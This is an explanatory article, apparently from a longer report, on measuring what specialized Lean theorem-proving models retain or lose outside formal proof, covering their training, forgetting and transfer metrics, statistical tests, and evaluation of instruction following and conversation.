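# Measuring what specialized theorem-proving models can do outside formal proof

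## Specialized provers and the question of their other abilities

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find mathematical proofs. In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) trace the use of language models in the field to GPT-f, which OpenAI trained on existing proofs in 2020 to suggest one proof step at a time while a search program chose among the suggestions. Many newer models write the whole proof at once. The open models that researchers usually compare are specialized provers, which are language models trained further, mostly on proofs in a formal language. The standard examples are Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, all from 2025.

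Developers build a specialized prover by giving a more general model extra training in formal proof. The general model may already be able to hold a conversation, write ordinary software or work out a plan. An off-domain capability is an ability that the extra training neither demonstrated nor rewarded. A prover might keep such an ability, lose it, or lose only the tendency to use it, and its proving scores do not show which.

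### What a Lean proof is

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. It represents a mathematical statement as a type (roughly, a description of a kind of object) and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has that type, and Lean rejects any proof that fails this check.

The whole Lean proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n is `theorem t (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`, where `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition. The kernel accepts it because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. The same one-word proof fails for 0 + n = n, which is also true but needs an argument by induction that Lean does not fill in.

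Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands that break a goal into smaller goals until none remain. They also use Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems. An author can mark an unfinished step with `sorry` and the file will still compile, so evaluators reject any proof that contains it. They also reject any proof that alters the statement it was supposed to prove.

The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. If a model produces a thousand wrong attempts and one right one, the right one is as valid as a proof by a professional mathematician, so trusting the proof does not require trusting the model.

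The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant, and they often get this wrong. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) reports several errors in miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition problems written in Lean. One problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the value of f(4, 1981), but the Lean version requires only a general relation between successive values, which is one step toward the answer. The Lean version of another problem omits the half of the question that asks when equality holds. The paper also reports that when people inspected a sample of the problems that no model had solved in an older training set, over 80% were bad translations of the original mathematics.

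### How developers make a prover

The provers were built from quite different starting models, so the abilities they began with also differ. Lin and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, general models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) started from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been trained on text but not yet as an assistant.

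Formal proofs are scarce compared with ordinary text, so developers generate most of the proofs they need. In a loop called expert iteration, the current model attempts many statements, Lean rejects the failed proofs, and the remaining proofs become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The improved model then retries the statements that the previous one failed to prove.

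Goedel-Prover-V2 got its first training examples from an existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lin and colleagues then added examples of repairing failed proofs using Lean's error messages. Later they added new problems, some of which a general model had written to be a little easier than ones the prover failed or a little harder than ones it solved. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), all five of whom worked on the prover, put the total at about 1.8 million examples. They measured the effect of the training by comparing the prover with Qwen3-32B, which used a search tool for Mathlib and proved 14.3% of the 244 miniF2F test problems at pass@32, meaning that at least one of 32 sampled answers succeeded. The finished prover proved 87.7% without using the tool. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the gain was much smaller, from 13.4% to 22.6%.

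Some SFT examples combine Lean code with ordinary-language reasoning. Ren and colleagues prompted the general model DeepSeek-V3 to reason through a problem in ordinary language and write a skeleton of the Lean proof with gaps, which a small 7-billion-parameter prover filled. They joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a training example, and mixed a few hundred of these with plain Lean proofs. According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina-Prover's developers started with finished formal proofs and had general reasoning models write out the thinking that might have led to them. Both methods train the prover on ordinary-language mathematical reasoning as well as Lean.

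Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. In each round for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues drew 256 problems and had the model write 32 proofs for each. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Early in the training, they also penalized proofs that departed from the model's own sketch. Lean has to run so often during RL that developers have written separate software for this, such as the *Kimina Lean Server*, which runs many copies of Lean in parallel.

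Goedel-Prover-V2's RL stage was short: one pass over about 46,000 inputs for the smaller model and 67,000 for the larger. Half of the inputs called for a complete proof and half for the repair of a failed one. Lin and colleagues made two further choices that bear on off-domain capabilities, although they made them for other reasons. They removed the term (KL regularization) that normally penalizes a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, because they wanted it to explore more. And after both SFT and RL they averaged the trained model with the base model, using the formula

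(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters, θ for the trained model's, and α for a number between 0 and 1. Training had made the model's proofs too alike, and averaging brought back some variety. It also means that the released prover contains, quite literally, a share of its starting weights. Whether that share preserves any particular ability is something only a test can show.

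### Why the other abilities matter

Checked proofs appeal to people who doubt that anyone will soon be able to trust what a powerful AI system says. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), proposed building AI systems that provably satisfy requirements written by humans, with AI doing much of the verification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), described a family of such approaches. Each combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within that model. Finding such a proof might take a huge and opaque model, but nobody needs to trust that model because a small program that people can inspect can check the proof.

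There is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that a narrow prover is safer to run than a general model. RL rewarded Goedel-Prover-V2 only for Lean proofs, so this training gave it no practice in persuading people or acting in the world, and it may have lost some of its starting model's abilities. Chung and colleagues found that it had almost entirely stopped making valid calls to external tools. Provers can be narrow even within mathematics. Srinivasan and Patawar wrote 90 theorems in combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, which Mathlib does not cover. Existing specialized provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, while a general model without special aids proved 58.9%.

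But the proposals for guaranteed safety do not imply that the model is "safe to run", because a certificate covers only the proof that the checker examined. The same model could write something quite different in response to another prompt or when connected to other software, and "safe to run" is a claim about those cases too.

The opposing view is that a prover inherits general abilities from its starting model and that the extra training mostly hides them. Chung and colleagues come close to this view. After a little further training restored tool use, they concluded that even highly specialized models "retain a latent capacity for general tool use". Their evidence covers one ability in one family of models, so extending it to planning or persuasion is conjecture. Still, it weakens any argument that a prover lacks an ability because it failed a test of it. The combinatorics result is also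 weak evidence that provers are narrow, because they had never seen the relevant definitions and lemmas, and that gap has little to do with whether a model can hold a conversation.

Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on three sets of Lean problems, and Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on five. Neither team reports a score for its prover on anything other than formal proof, so their evaluations do not show what else the provers can do.

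### Ability, performance and inclination

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a model's abilities, its test performance and its inclinations. An ability is what the model could do under the best conditions anyone could arrange. Performance is what it did on a particular test, with a particular prompt and number of attempts. An inclination is what it tends to do when it could do several things.

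DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B shows how far a model's performance can fall short of its ability. On the miniF2F test problems, it scored 61.9% with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. When Ren and colleagues switched to a prompt that asks for Lean code without written reasoning, the same weights scored 78.3% with 8,192 attempts. The much smaller 7-billion-parameter version, running without written reasoning, solved 13 college-level competition problems that the large one had missed, often with a technique for finite sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the true level may be much higher.

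A prover that never writes persuasive messages may be unable to, or it may be able to but not do so because its training pushed every answer towards Lean. The two cases look the same in ordinary use, but in the second, a better prompt or a little more training can bring out the ability. Anyone who relies on a prover's narrowness for safety needs to know which case they have.

### Provers against general models

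When Lin and colleagues released Goedel-Prover-V2 in the summer of 2025, it was the strongest open prover, and general models were poor at writing complete Lean proofs. General models have since caught up with specialized provers in some areas and overtaken them in others. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, the branch that deals with limits and continuity. Level I has 100 undergraduate textbook exercises, and Level II has 100 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved at pass@8.

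| Model | Type | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general, closed | 16.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general, closed | 13.00 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general, closed | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | general, open | 5.56 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | general, open | 3.14 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | specialized, open | 6.86 | 0.44 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialized, open | 5.05 | 0.00 |
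| Kimina-Prover-72B | specialized, open | 3.11 | 0.00 |

At Level I the best prover still beat every open general model and narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.5 proved more than twice as many theorems. Scores at Level II were very low. Pu and colleagues sampled 32 proofs per theorem from the open models and used them to estimate pass@8. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 0.44% comes from one theorem, which it proved in two of its 32 attempts. GPT-5.5 proved five theorems with eight attempts at each.

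The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the provers. Pu and colleagues ran the test on a 2026 version of Mathlib, whereas Lin and colleagues and Ren and colleagues had evaluated their provers on Lean 4.9, a much older release. Pu and colleagues list references to nonexistent Mathlib results as one of the two main causes of failure, but Mathlib's maintainers often rename and retire theorems, so some of those references may have been correct in the version that a prover learned. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small general model whose training included a large number of Lean proofs, scored 3.59% at Level I, above several much larger general models.

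Tools widen the gap. Without training a general model any further, Srinivasan and Patawar gave it their library of definitions, a planning stage and feedback from Lean, and it proved 96.7% of their 90 theorems on words. They wrote both the library and the test, and they say their system is less competitive on mathematics outside that field.

Specialized provers remain useful as parts of larger systems. The system in *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to attempt a theorem directly and breaks the theorem into smaller pieces when those attempts fail. Ren and colleagues report a similar division of labour, in which DeepSeek-V3 planned the proofs and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the details. Together they solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems, almost as many as the 671-billion-parameter prover, although those problems had also been used in training. People who want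 an open model they can run on their own machines, retrain, and call thousands of times at low cost still have the most reason to use a specialized prover.

A prover's narrowness offers little protection, because a general model often does the planning alongside it and anyone who has the weights can train it further. Someone who picks a narrow prover for safety now gives up proving power on the harder mathematics in MA-ProofBench. Whether the prover is safer depends on its off-domain abilities, and Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were released without measurements of these.

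## How to calculate what a model lost and gained

To measure a prover's abilities outside formal proof, an evaluator gives the same questions to the prover and the model it was trained from, then compares their answers. Subtracting one average score from the other can miss large changes, because each question the prover newly gets wrong cancels out one it newly gets right.

### Four outcomes for each question

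*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly before and after a stage of training. The table applies this scheme to two invented provers, each tested on 100 multiple-choice questions.

| Before → after | Name of the outcome | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | retention | 70 | 55 |
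| right → wrong | forgetting | 10 | 25 |
| wrong → right | backward transfer | 0 | 15 |
| wrong → wrong | non-acquisition | 20 | 5 |

Both provers fell from 80% to 70%, yet Prover B changed its result on 40 questions and Prover A on only 10. Harmon and colleagues therefore report two numbers, where N is the number of questions:

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

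The change in average accuracy always equals backward transfer (BT) minus forgetting (F), and it is −10 points for both provers.

Harmon and colleagues argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, so remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. F matters most to someone who wants a prover to stay useful for general work, but anyone who relies on the prover being narrow should also look at BT, which counts questions that the prover answers and its starting model did not.

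Neither number shows why an answer changed. Harmon and colleagues point out that a newly wrong answer may come from a prompt that no longer elicits knowledge the model still has, and that newly right answers often come from better elicitation.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some answers change because the model guessed both times and was lucky once. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Write p for accuracy before training and q for accuracy after it. Among random guesses there are on average k − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so the share of questions that the model got right by luck before training is (1 − p)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share it got wrong after training gives the forgetting expected from chance:

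F_chance = (1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

The chance term for backward transfer multiplies the share wrong before by the share right by luck after, which comes to the same number. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from each raw figure and replace any negative result with zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

BT_true = max(BT − F_chance, 0)

In their worked example, a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. They describe this as 10% raw forgetting and "only about 6%" after the correction, but their formula gives 8 points, because the chance term is 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points. The 6% also appears in the version of the paper published at a conference in 2026.

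The example also assumes that, as with Prover A, no question went from wrong to right. For Prover B, which has the same two averages, the formulas give 23 points of forgetting and 13 of backward transfer. Some questions probably would go from wrong to right if the model guesses the way Harmon and colleagues assume. It would have guessed at the 20 questions in every 100 that it got wrong the first time, and if it guessed at them again it would get about five right.

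Harmon and colleagues also calculate a ceiling for each measure, which is the share of questions that the model truly knew:

F_max = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

BT_max = (kq − 1)/(k − 1)

In the example these are 73.3% and 60%. The ceilings help because a model can only lose ability that its starting model had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model tuned for mathematics, scored 16.8 points lower than its starting model in logic and 17.1 points lower in science and technology. The ceilings were 53.9 and 40.7 points, so it lost about 31% of the starting model's ability in logic and 42% in science and technology.

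Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general model trained further on large amounts of code, is a real example of losses and gains nearly cancelling. After the chance correction, it lost 9.5 points in logic and gained 9.7. The estimated share of logic questions it answered correctly other than by chance fell only from 52.5% to 51.9%. Across all categories, it lost 7.6 points and gained 6.2.

Some of that movement is probably still guessing, because the correction is too small when a model guesses at the same questions both times. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses at the rest scores 62.5%. If it takes the test twice with no training in between, 9.4% of all questions will go from right to wrong by luck (half the questions, times a 1/4 chance of being right first, times a 3/4 chance of being wrong next). The formula subtracts only 4.7 points, so the other 4.7 look like forgetting.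 It subtracts too little because it uses the model's error rate on the whole test, 37.5%, instead of its 75% error rate on the questions it guesses at.

Real models do not guess quite so randomly, since they tend to favour the same wrong answer each time. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, offers a rough check. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training left it largely unchanged, and it lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. It knew about 79% of the answers, and at that level random guessing among four options would have left about 3 points each way after the correction. So the leftover noise seems smaller than the calculation suggests, although it is probably larger for models that know less.

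A better check is to run the starting model twice and count how many answers change between runs. Forgetting in the prover has to exceed this count to be distinguished from run-to-run variation. The conference version of Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) advises computing the mean and variance over several random seeds. This shows how much the estimate varies between runs, but averaging does not remove an error that appears in every run.

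### The Transferability Index

F and BT each describe one test at a time. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a single number to measure how far a gain in mathematics carries over to other abilities. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups of four. The first group tests mathematics. The second tests other kinds of reasoning, in science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medical exams (HeadQA). The third, "non-reasoning" group tests conversation about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval).

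For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain, (new score − old score)/old score, and then average the gains within each group. The Transferability Index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A TI above zero counts as positive transfer. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers, and others learned by SFT from solutions written by a larger model. These are the scores used to calculate the RL version's non-reasoning index.

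| Benchmark | Group | Base model | RL model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% |
| CoQA | non-reasoning | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | non-reasoning | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | non-reasoning | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% |
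| HaluEval | non-reasoning | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% |

The average gain is 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% in the non-reasoning group, so the index is 51.6/175.9, or 29.3%, as Huan and colleagues report. But most of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%. Without CoQA, the index falls to 4.6%.

The SFT version that learned from solutions written without an extended chain of reasoning (the "no-think" version) is a stranger case. Its index for other reasoning is about 741, against 79.6 for the RL version. Its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%. It gained 14% on GPQA but lost 21% on LiveCodeBench and 7% on HeadQA. The average change is +134%, but only because of ACPBench. Without that benchmark, the index would be about −25.

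A model can also get a higher index by improving less at mathematics, because the denominator is its average relative gain in mathematics. The no-think version's gain was only 18%, about a tenth of the RL version's, so the same improvement elsewhere produces an index about ten times as large. Yet the RL version scored higher on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA, and only a few points lower on ACPBench.

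Very low starting scores are also a problem, because the formula divides by them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base scored zero on both AIME tests, so its relative gains there are undefined. Huan and colleagues report an index of 104.5 for the RL version of this model in non-reasoning tasks, which can be reproduced only by leaving out those two tests. The index comes mainly from gains on CoQA, from 0.3 to 1.3, and HaluEval, from 1.1 to 2.1. The model's scores on MC-TACO and IFEval fell slightly.

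When the gain in mathematics is positive, the sign of the index shows whether the average relative change in the other group was a rise or a fall, though a single benchmark can determine the sign. The size of the index is hard to interpret and does not justify ranking models by it. Plain scores are better evidence of whether RL preserves other abilities better than SFT. On all four non-reasoning benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter RL version beat both SFT versions trained on the same problems. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes this advantage to training on the model's own outputs, whether or not the training signal comes from RL.

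### Choices that change the answer

The formulas take each answer as simply right or wrong, and much depends on how an evaluator arrives at that mark.

The size of a loss depends on which model you compare with. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the assistant that the Qwen team made from the same base model. The assistant can answer with or without long reasoning first. On IFEval, the SFT version trained on solutions with long reasoning scored 42.3. That is 26.9 points below the base model's 69.2, 0.6 points below the assistant's 42.9 with reasoning, and 48.2 points below the assistant's 90.5 without it.

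A similar problem arises when models are trained in several stages. Harmon and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had the knowledge to answer 74.2% of their liberal arts questions. Their estimate was 49.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was built on Qwen2.5-7B, and 56.2% for a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reasoning model is 6.7 points above Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 18 points below Qwen2.5-7B.

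The right baseline for measuring the effect of prover training is the exact model the training started from, which for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is DeepSeek-V3-Base. Comparing the prover with the finished assistant, DeepSeek-V3, could show a large "loss" of conversational skill that the prover never had. That comparison is still useful for someone choosing between the two, as long as nobody presents the gap as the effect of training on proofs.

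The **chat template** is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Base models have little or no training with it. When Harmon and colleagues used it on models trained further on code, the models appeared to have forgotten a lot, mainly because they answered general questions with code in which the answer was hard to find. Most of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the models were shown a few worked examples instead of the template.

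For a prover, both results are worth reporting, because the one with examples is closer to what the model can do and the one with the template is closer to what a user would see. Examples do not suit every test. Harmon and colleagues left the safety and truthfulness benchmarks out of comparisons that involved base models, because those benchmarks measure default behaviour, which the examples would have influenced.

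Harmon and colleagues asked models to end with a line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. Some models trained on code gave the numerical value of the right option, and others put the answer inside a Python program. A script that checks only for the letter marks these answers wrong, so the model appears to have forgotten something it just answered correctly. A prover that put its answer in a comment in a Lean file would be marked wrong for the same reason. The simplest way to catch this is to read a sample of the newly wrong answers. Harmon and colleagues did this and found that the apparent forgetting in several models came mainly from weaker instruction-following.

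Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second attempt can give a different result. Huan and colleagues averaged ten samples per problem on AIME and three on MATH500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. On several other benchmarks, including CoQA and IFEval, they took a single answer, choosing the most likely word at each step. Prover developers usually report pass@k instead of average scores like these, and comparing one model's pass@32 with another's average accuracy would be meaningless.

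Evaluations limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can write, and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets the question wrong. Harmon and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, which they found was enough, but gave the Qwen2.5-Math models only about 4,000 because that was the longest text those models had been trained on. The Qwen2.5-Math models showed some of the heaviest forgetting in the study, and the shorter limit may be part of the reason.

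Reasoning models run into these limits easily. In an example from Huan and colleagues, an SFT model asked to write a resignation email produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about how to lay out its reply. Provers trained to write long proofs and explanations could have the same problem on ordinary questions.

An evaluator can vary all of these settings to get a model's best performance, but has to put the same effort into both models. Tuning the prompt only for the prover would hide real losses, and tuning it only for the starting model would show losses that aren't real.

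### Whether a difference could be luck

Even with the settings fixed, two models can score differently by chance, so we need to estimate how often a gap at least this large would appear if the training had no effect on average.

The usual calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. With 100 questions each, a fall from 80% to 70% gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. This is too weak to count as evidence of a change by the common standard of 0.05. Provers A and B get the same result because the calculation uses only their average scores.

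A paired test uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. The standard one for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that changed, meaning those that only one of the models got right. If training had no overall effect, each changed question would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. For Prover A, all ten changes were losses, and a fair coin lands on the same side ten times in a row about twice in a thousand tries. For Prover B, 25 of the 40 changes were losses, and a split at least that uneven happens about 15% of the time. So the same fall of 10 points is strong evidence of a decline for Prover A but weak evidence for Prover B.

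McNemar's test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains, so it would not detect a change in a prover that lost 20 correct answers and gained 20. To detect such a change, the evaluator has to compare the total number of losses and gains with the total between two runs of the starting model. If each question has several sampled answers, the evaluator can calculate the change in success rate for each question and test whether the average change differs from zero.

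The number of questions matters as well. The standard error of a score s on n questions, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew new questions of the same kind, is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

Each AIME has 30 problems. For a model that scores 38% in one pass, the standard error is 8.9 points, so a 95% range runs from roughly 21% to 55%. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a score of 87.8% has a standard error of 1.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and an evaluator who wants an error of 2 points at a score of 50% needs 625. The standard error formula gives zero when a model gets nothing right, so that case needs a different calculation.

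Repeated sampling removes only some of the uncertainty in a score. Huan and colleagues sampled each of the 30 AIME problems ten times, and if someone repeated the test on the same problems, the score would typically move by less than 3 points. But if the model always solves some of the problems and never solves the rest, the standard error for new problems of the same kind is still close to 9 points. Their RL version scored 38.0 on AIME 2025 and the better SFT version 37.0, a gap of three attempts in 300, which is no evidence that either is better.

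Small tests also make the Transferability Index less stable. The base model scored 9.3% on AIME 2025, which is fewer than three of the 30 problems. If it had solved one more problem, the RL version's relative gain on that test would have been about 201% instead of 309%.

Finally, an evaluator who runs many tests will find some differences by chance. Harmon and colleagues divided their twelve benchmarks into close to 100 subjects. If training had changed nothing and an evaluator tested each subject at the 0.05 level, about five would appear to have changed. Evaluators can guard against this by naming the abilities they care about before seeing any scores, or by setting a much stricter threshold for each test.

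## Tests of conversation and planning

Every calculation of forgetting or backward transfer depends on marking answers right or wrong, and a prover's answers can be hard to mark. If a prover answers a question about a birthday party with a Lean file, it may have failed to understand the question, or it may have understood it and answered in the wrong language. The standard tests of conversation and planning are meant for general models, and many of their scoring programs give zero in both cases.

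### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which uses only instructions that a program can check and so leaves out qualities that are hard for a program to judge, such as humor. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to 487 words.

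Evaluators can count successes by instruction or by prompt. If a prompt has three instructions and a model follows two, it scores 67% by instruction but 0% by prompt, because a prompt counts only if the model follows all its instructions. GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt in 2023, so it matters which score a paper reports. Huan and colleagues reported the instruction score.

Those are strict scores, for which the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring allows for harmless extras, such as an opening line like "Sure, here it is:". The program also checks versions of the reply with the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. It passes the reply if any of the eight versions, including the original, follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues warn that this lets some bad replies through,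 because a reply over the word limit may meet it once the first line is removed.

Loose scoring was designed for another purpose, but it could help with provers that put their whole reply in a code block. The first and last lines are then just the markers that open and close the block, so deleting them recovers the reply. A prover with a much higher loose score than strict score may be wrapping good replies in code. Loose scoring doesn't help when the reply comes after three paragraphs of proof planning.

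IFEval's main weakness is that it does not measure the quality of the reply. In the ice-rink prompt, the program checks only the word limit, so a one-line Lean theorem about addition passes. Short Lean files would also satisfy many bans on particular words. A prover that answered everything in Lean would therefore score above zero, and an evaluator could easily mistake that score for ability left over from the prover's starting model. To estimate the score that Lean output gets regardless of the prompt, an evaluator can run the IFEval checks on a few hundred unrelated Lean proofs and use the result as a baseline.

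*Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a stricter rule for an IFEval-style test. A reply gets zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or highly repetitive, no matter how many other instructions it follows. This would remove the unearned points, but it would also give zero both to a Lean file that ignores the question and to one that answers it correctly in a comment. For provers, it is better to record the language of the reply separately.

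IFEval is also becoming too easy for some models. Qwen3-14B scored 90.5 without long reasoning in tests by Huan and colleagues, which leaves little room to detect improvement, though evaluators can still measure a loss. IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023 and could be in training data. IFBench, from 2025, has 58 types of constraint, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as more challenging. A prover evaluation could reasonably use both.

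### Questions about a passage

*CoQA* is closer to a conversation. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired people up to talk about short passages, one asking questions and the other answering, and collected 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and expects visits from her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?"

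The last two questions mean little on their own. Reddy and colleagues gave people 300 questions of one or two words, and people scored 19.9 out of 100 without the earlier conversation, 79.8 when they could see the previous question and answer, and 86.4 when they could see the whole conversation. So CoQA tests whether a model can follow a conversation, though mostly over a turn or two.

The score, called F1, measures how many words a reply shares with a human answer:

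F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the human answer, and R is the share of the human answer's words that appear in the reply. Punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" don't count. If the human answer is "Three" and the model writes "Three", F1 is 1. If the model writes "Jessica is expecting three visitors", P is 1/5 and R is 1, so F1 falls to 0.33. If the model reasons for 200 words and mentions "three" once, F1 is about 0.01. An evaluator who doesn't remove a prover's reasoning before scoring could wrongly conclude that the prover has poor reading comprehension.

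Something like this may have happened to a model with no prover training. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.0 on CoQA in tests by Huan and colleagues, whereas the best system in 2018 had an F1 score of 65.4. Huan and colleagues call their measure accuracy, and it may be stricter than F1. Still, the 2025 model more likely scored low because it wrote too much than because it reads so much worse than the 2018 system. Harmon and colleagues had to set stopping points for base models in their own tests because these models sometimes answered a question and then carried on into the next ones.

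Even a perfect CoQA score would be weak evidence that a model can hold a conversation. The evaluator fills in the earlier turns with human answers, so the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. It also never has to ask a question or notice that the other person is confused. F1 measures word overlap, not meaning, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. When asked whether Jenny liked her new room, people answered both "yes" and "she loved it", which have no words in common. Collecting four human answers to each question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

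### Replies that someone has to judge

A person or another language model has to judge open-ended conversation, either by rating a reply or by picking the better of two. Unlike IFEval and CoQA, this method can reward a clear explanation, a suitable tone or a sensible follow-up question. Zhou and colleagues point out that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that a model's ratings are limited by the model's own ability. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* includes FollowBench among its tests, which covers instructions about style and situation that a simple program can't check. The judge for FollowBench is GPT-4o-mini, a small general model.

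Provers sometimes reply in Lean, which can bias a judge. The judge may mark down a correct answer for its odd form, or give a wrong one too much credit for looking technical. It helps to score separately whether each reply is in ordinary language and whether its content is right. If the judge is a model, people should also rate a sample of the replies, including some in Lean, to check that it isn't confusing the two.

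### Three ways to put the same question to a prover

Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code recovered much of their apparent loss after seeing a few worked examples. Provers might do the same, so an evaluator can ask each question under three conditions. The first gives only the question and any text it depends on. The second puts the question in the chat template and explicitly asks for ordinary language. The third shows a few questions with good answers before the real one.

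The table follows Jessica's "How many?" through all three. The replies are invented, and the human answer is "Three".

| Condition | What the model receives | Reply | Ordinary language? | Right content? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | The passage, the earlier questions and answers, and "How many?" | `def visitors : Nat := 3` | no | yes | 0 |
| Template and request | The same text in the chat template, with a request to answer in plain English and not in Lean | Jessica is expecting three visitors. | yes | yes | 0.33 |
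| Worked examples | The bare prompt, after three other passages with questions and short answers | Three | yes | yes | 1 |

The Lean reply defines the number of visitors as 3, so this prover read the passage correctly every time. Its F1 rose from 0 to 1 only because the form of its answer changed. If it had written "Two" after the worked examples, it would have used the right form but misread the passage. A Lean proof about prime numbers would be a different kind of failure because it contains no answer to mark, and evaluators should count such replies separately.

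Scoring content and form separately lets an evaluator calculate forgetting for each. A prover that gets the content right only after worked examples still has the ability but does not use it by default. A prover that gets the content wrong under all three conditions may have lost the ability, or may need more help than a few examples.

The conditions need adjusting for each test. CoQA's bare prompt includes earlier answers, which serve as short examples of the right form, so it is more helpful than a standalone question. Some IFEval prompts require the entire reply to be in JSON (a data format), in capital letters or in another language. A general request for plain English would contradict them, so the request should be only to avoid Lean. Any worked examples for IFEval should use different instructions from the ones being tested.

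The evaluator must test both models under all three conditions. If a question counts as known when any of the three replies is right, a model gets three attempts at it, so the starting model must get three as well.

### What counts as planning

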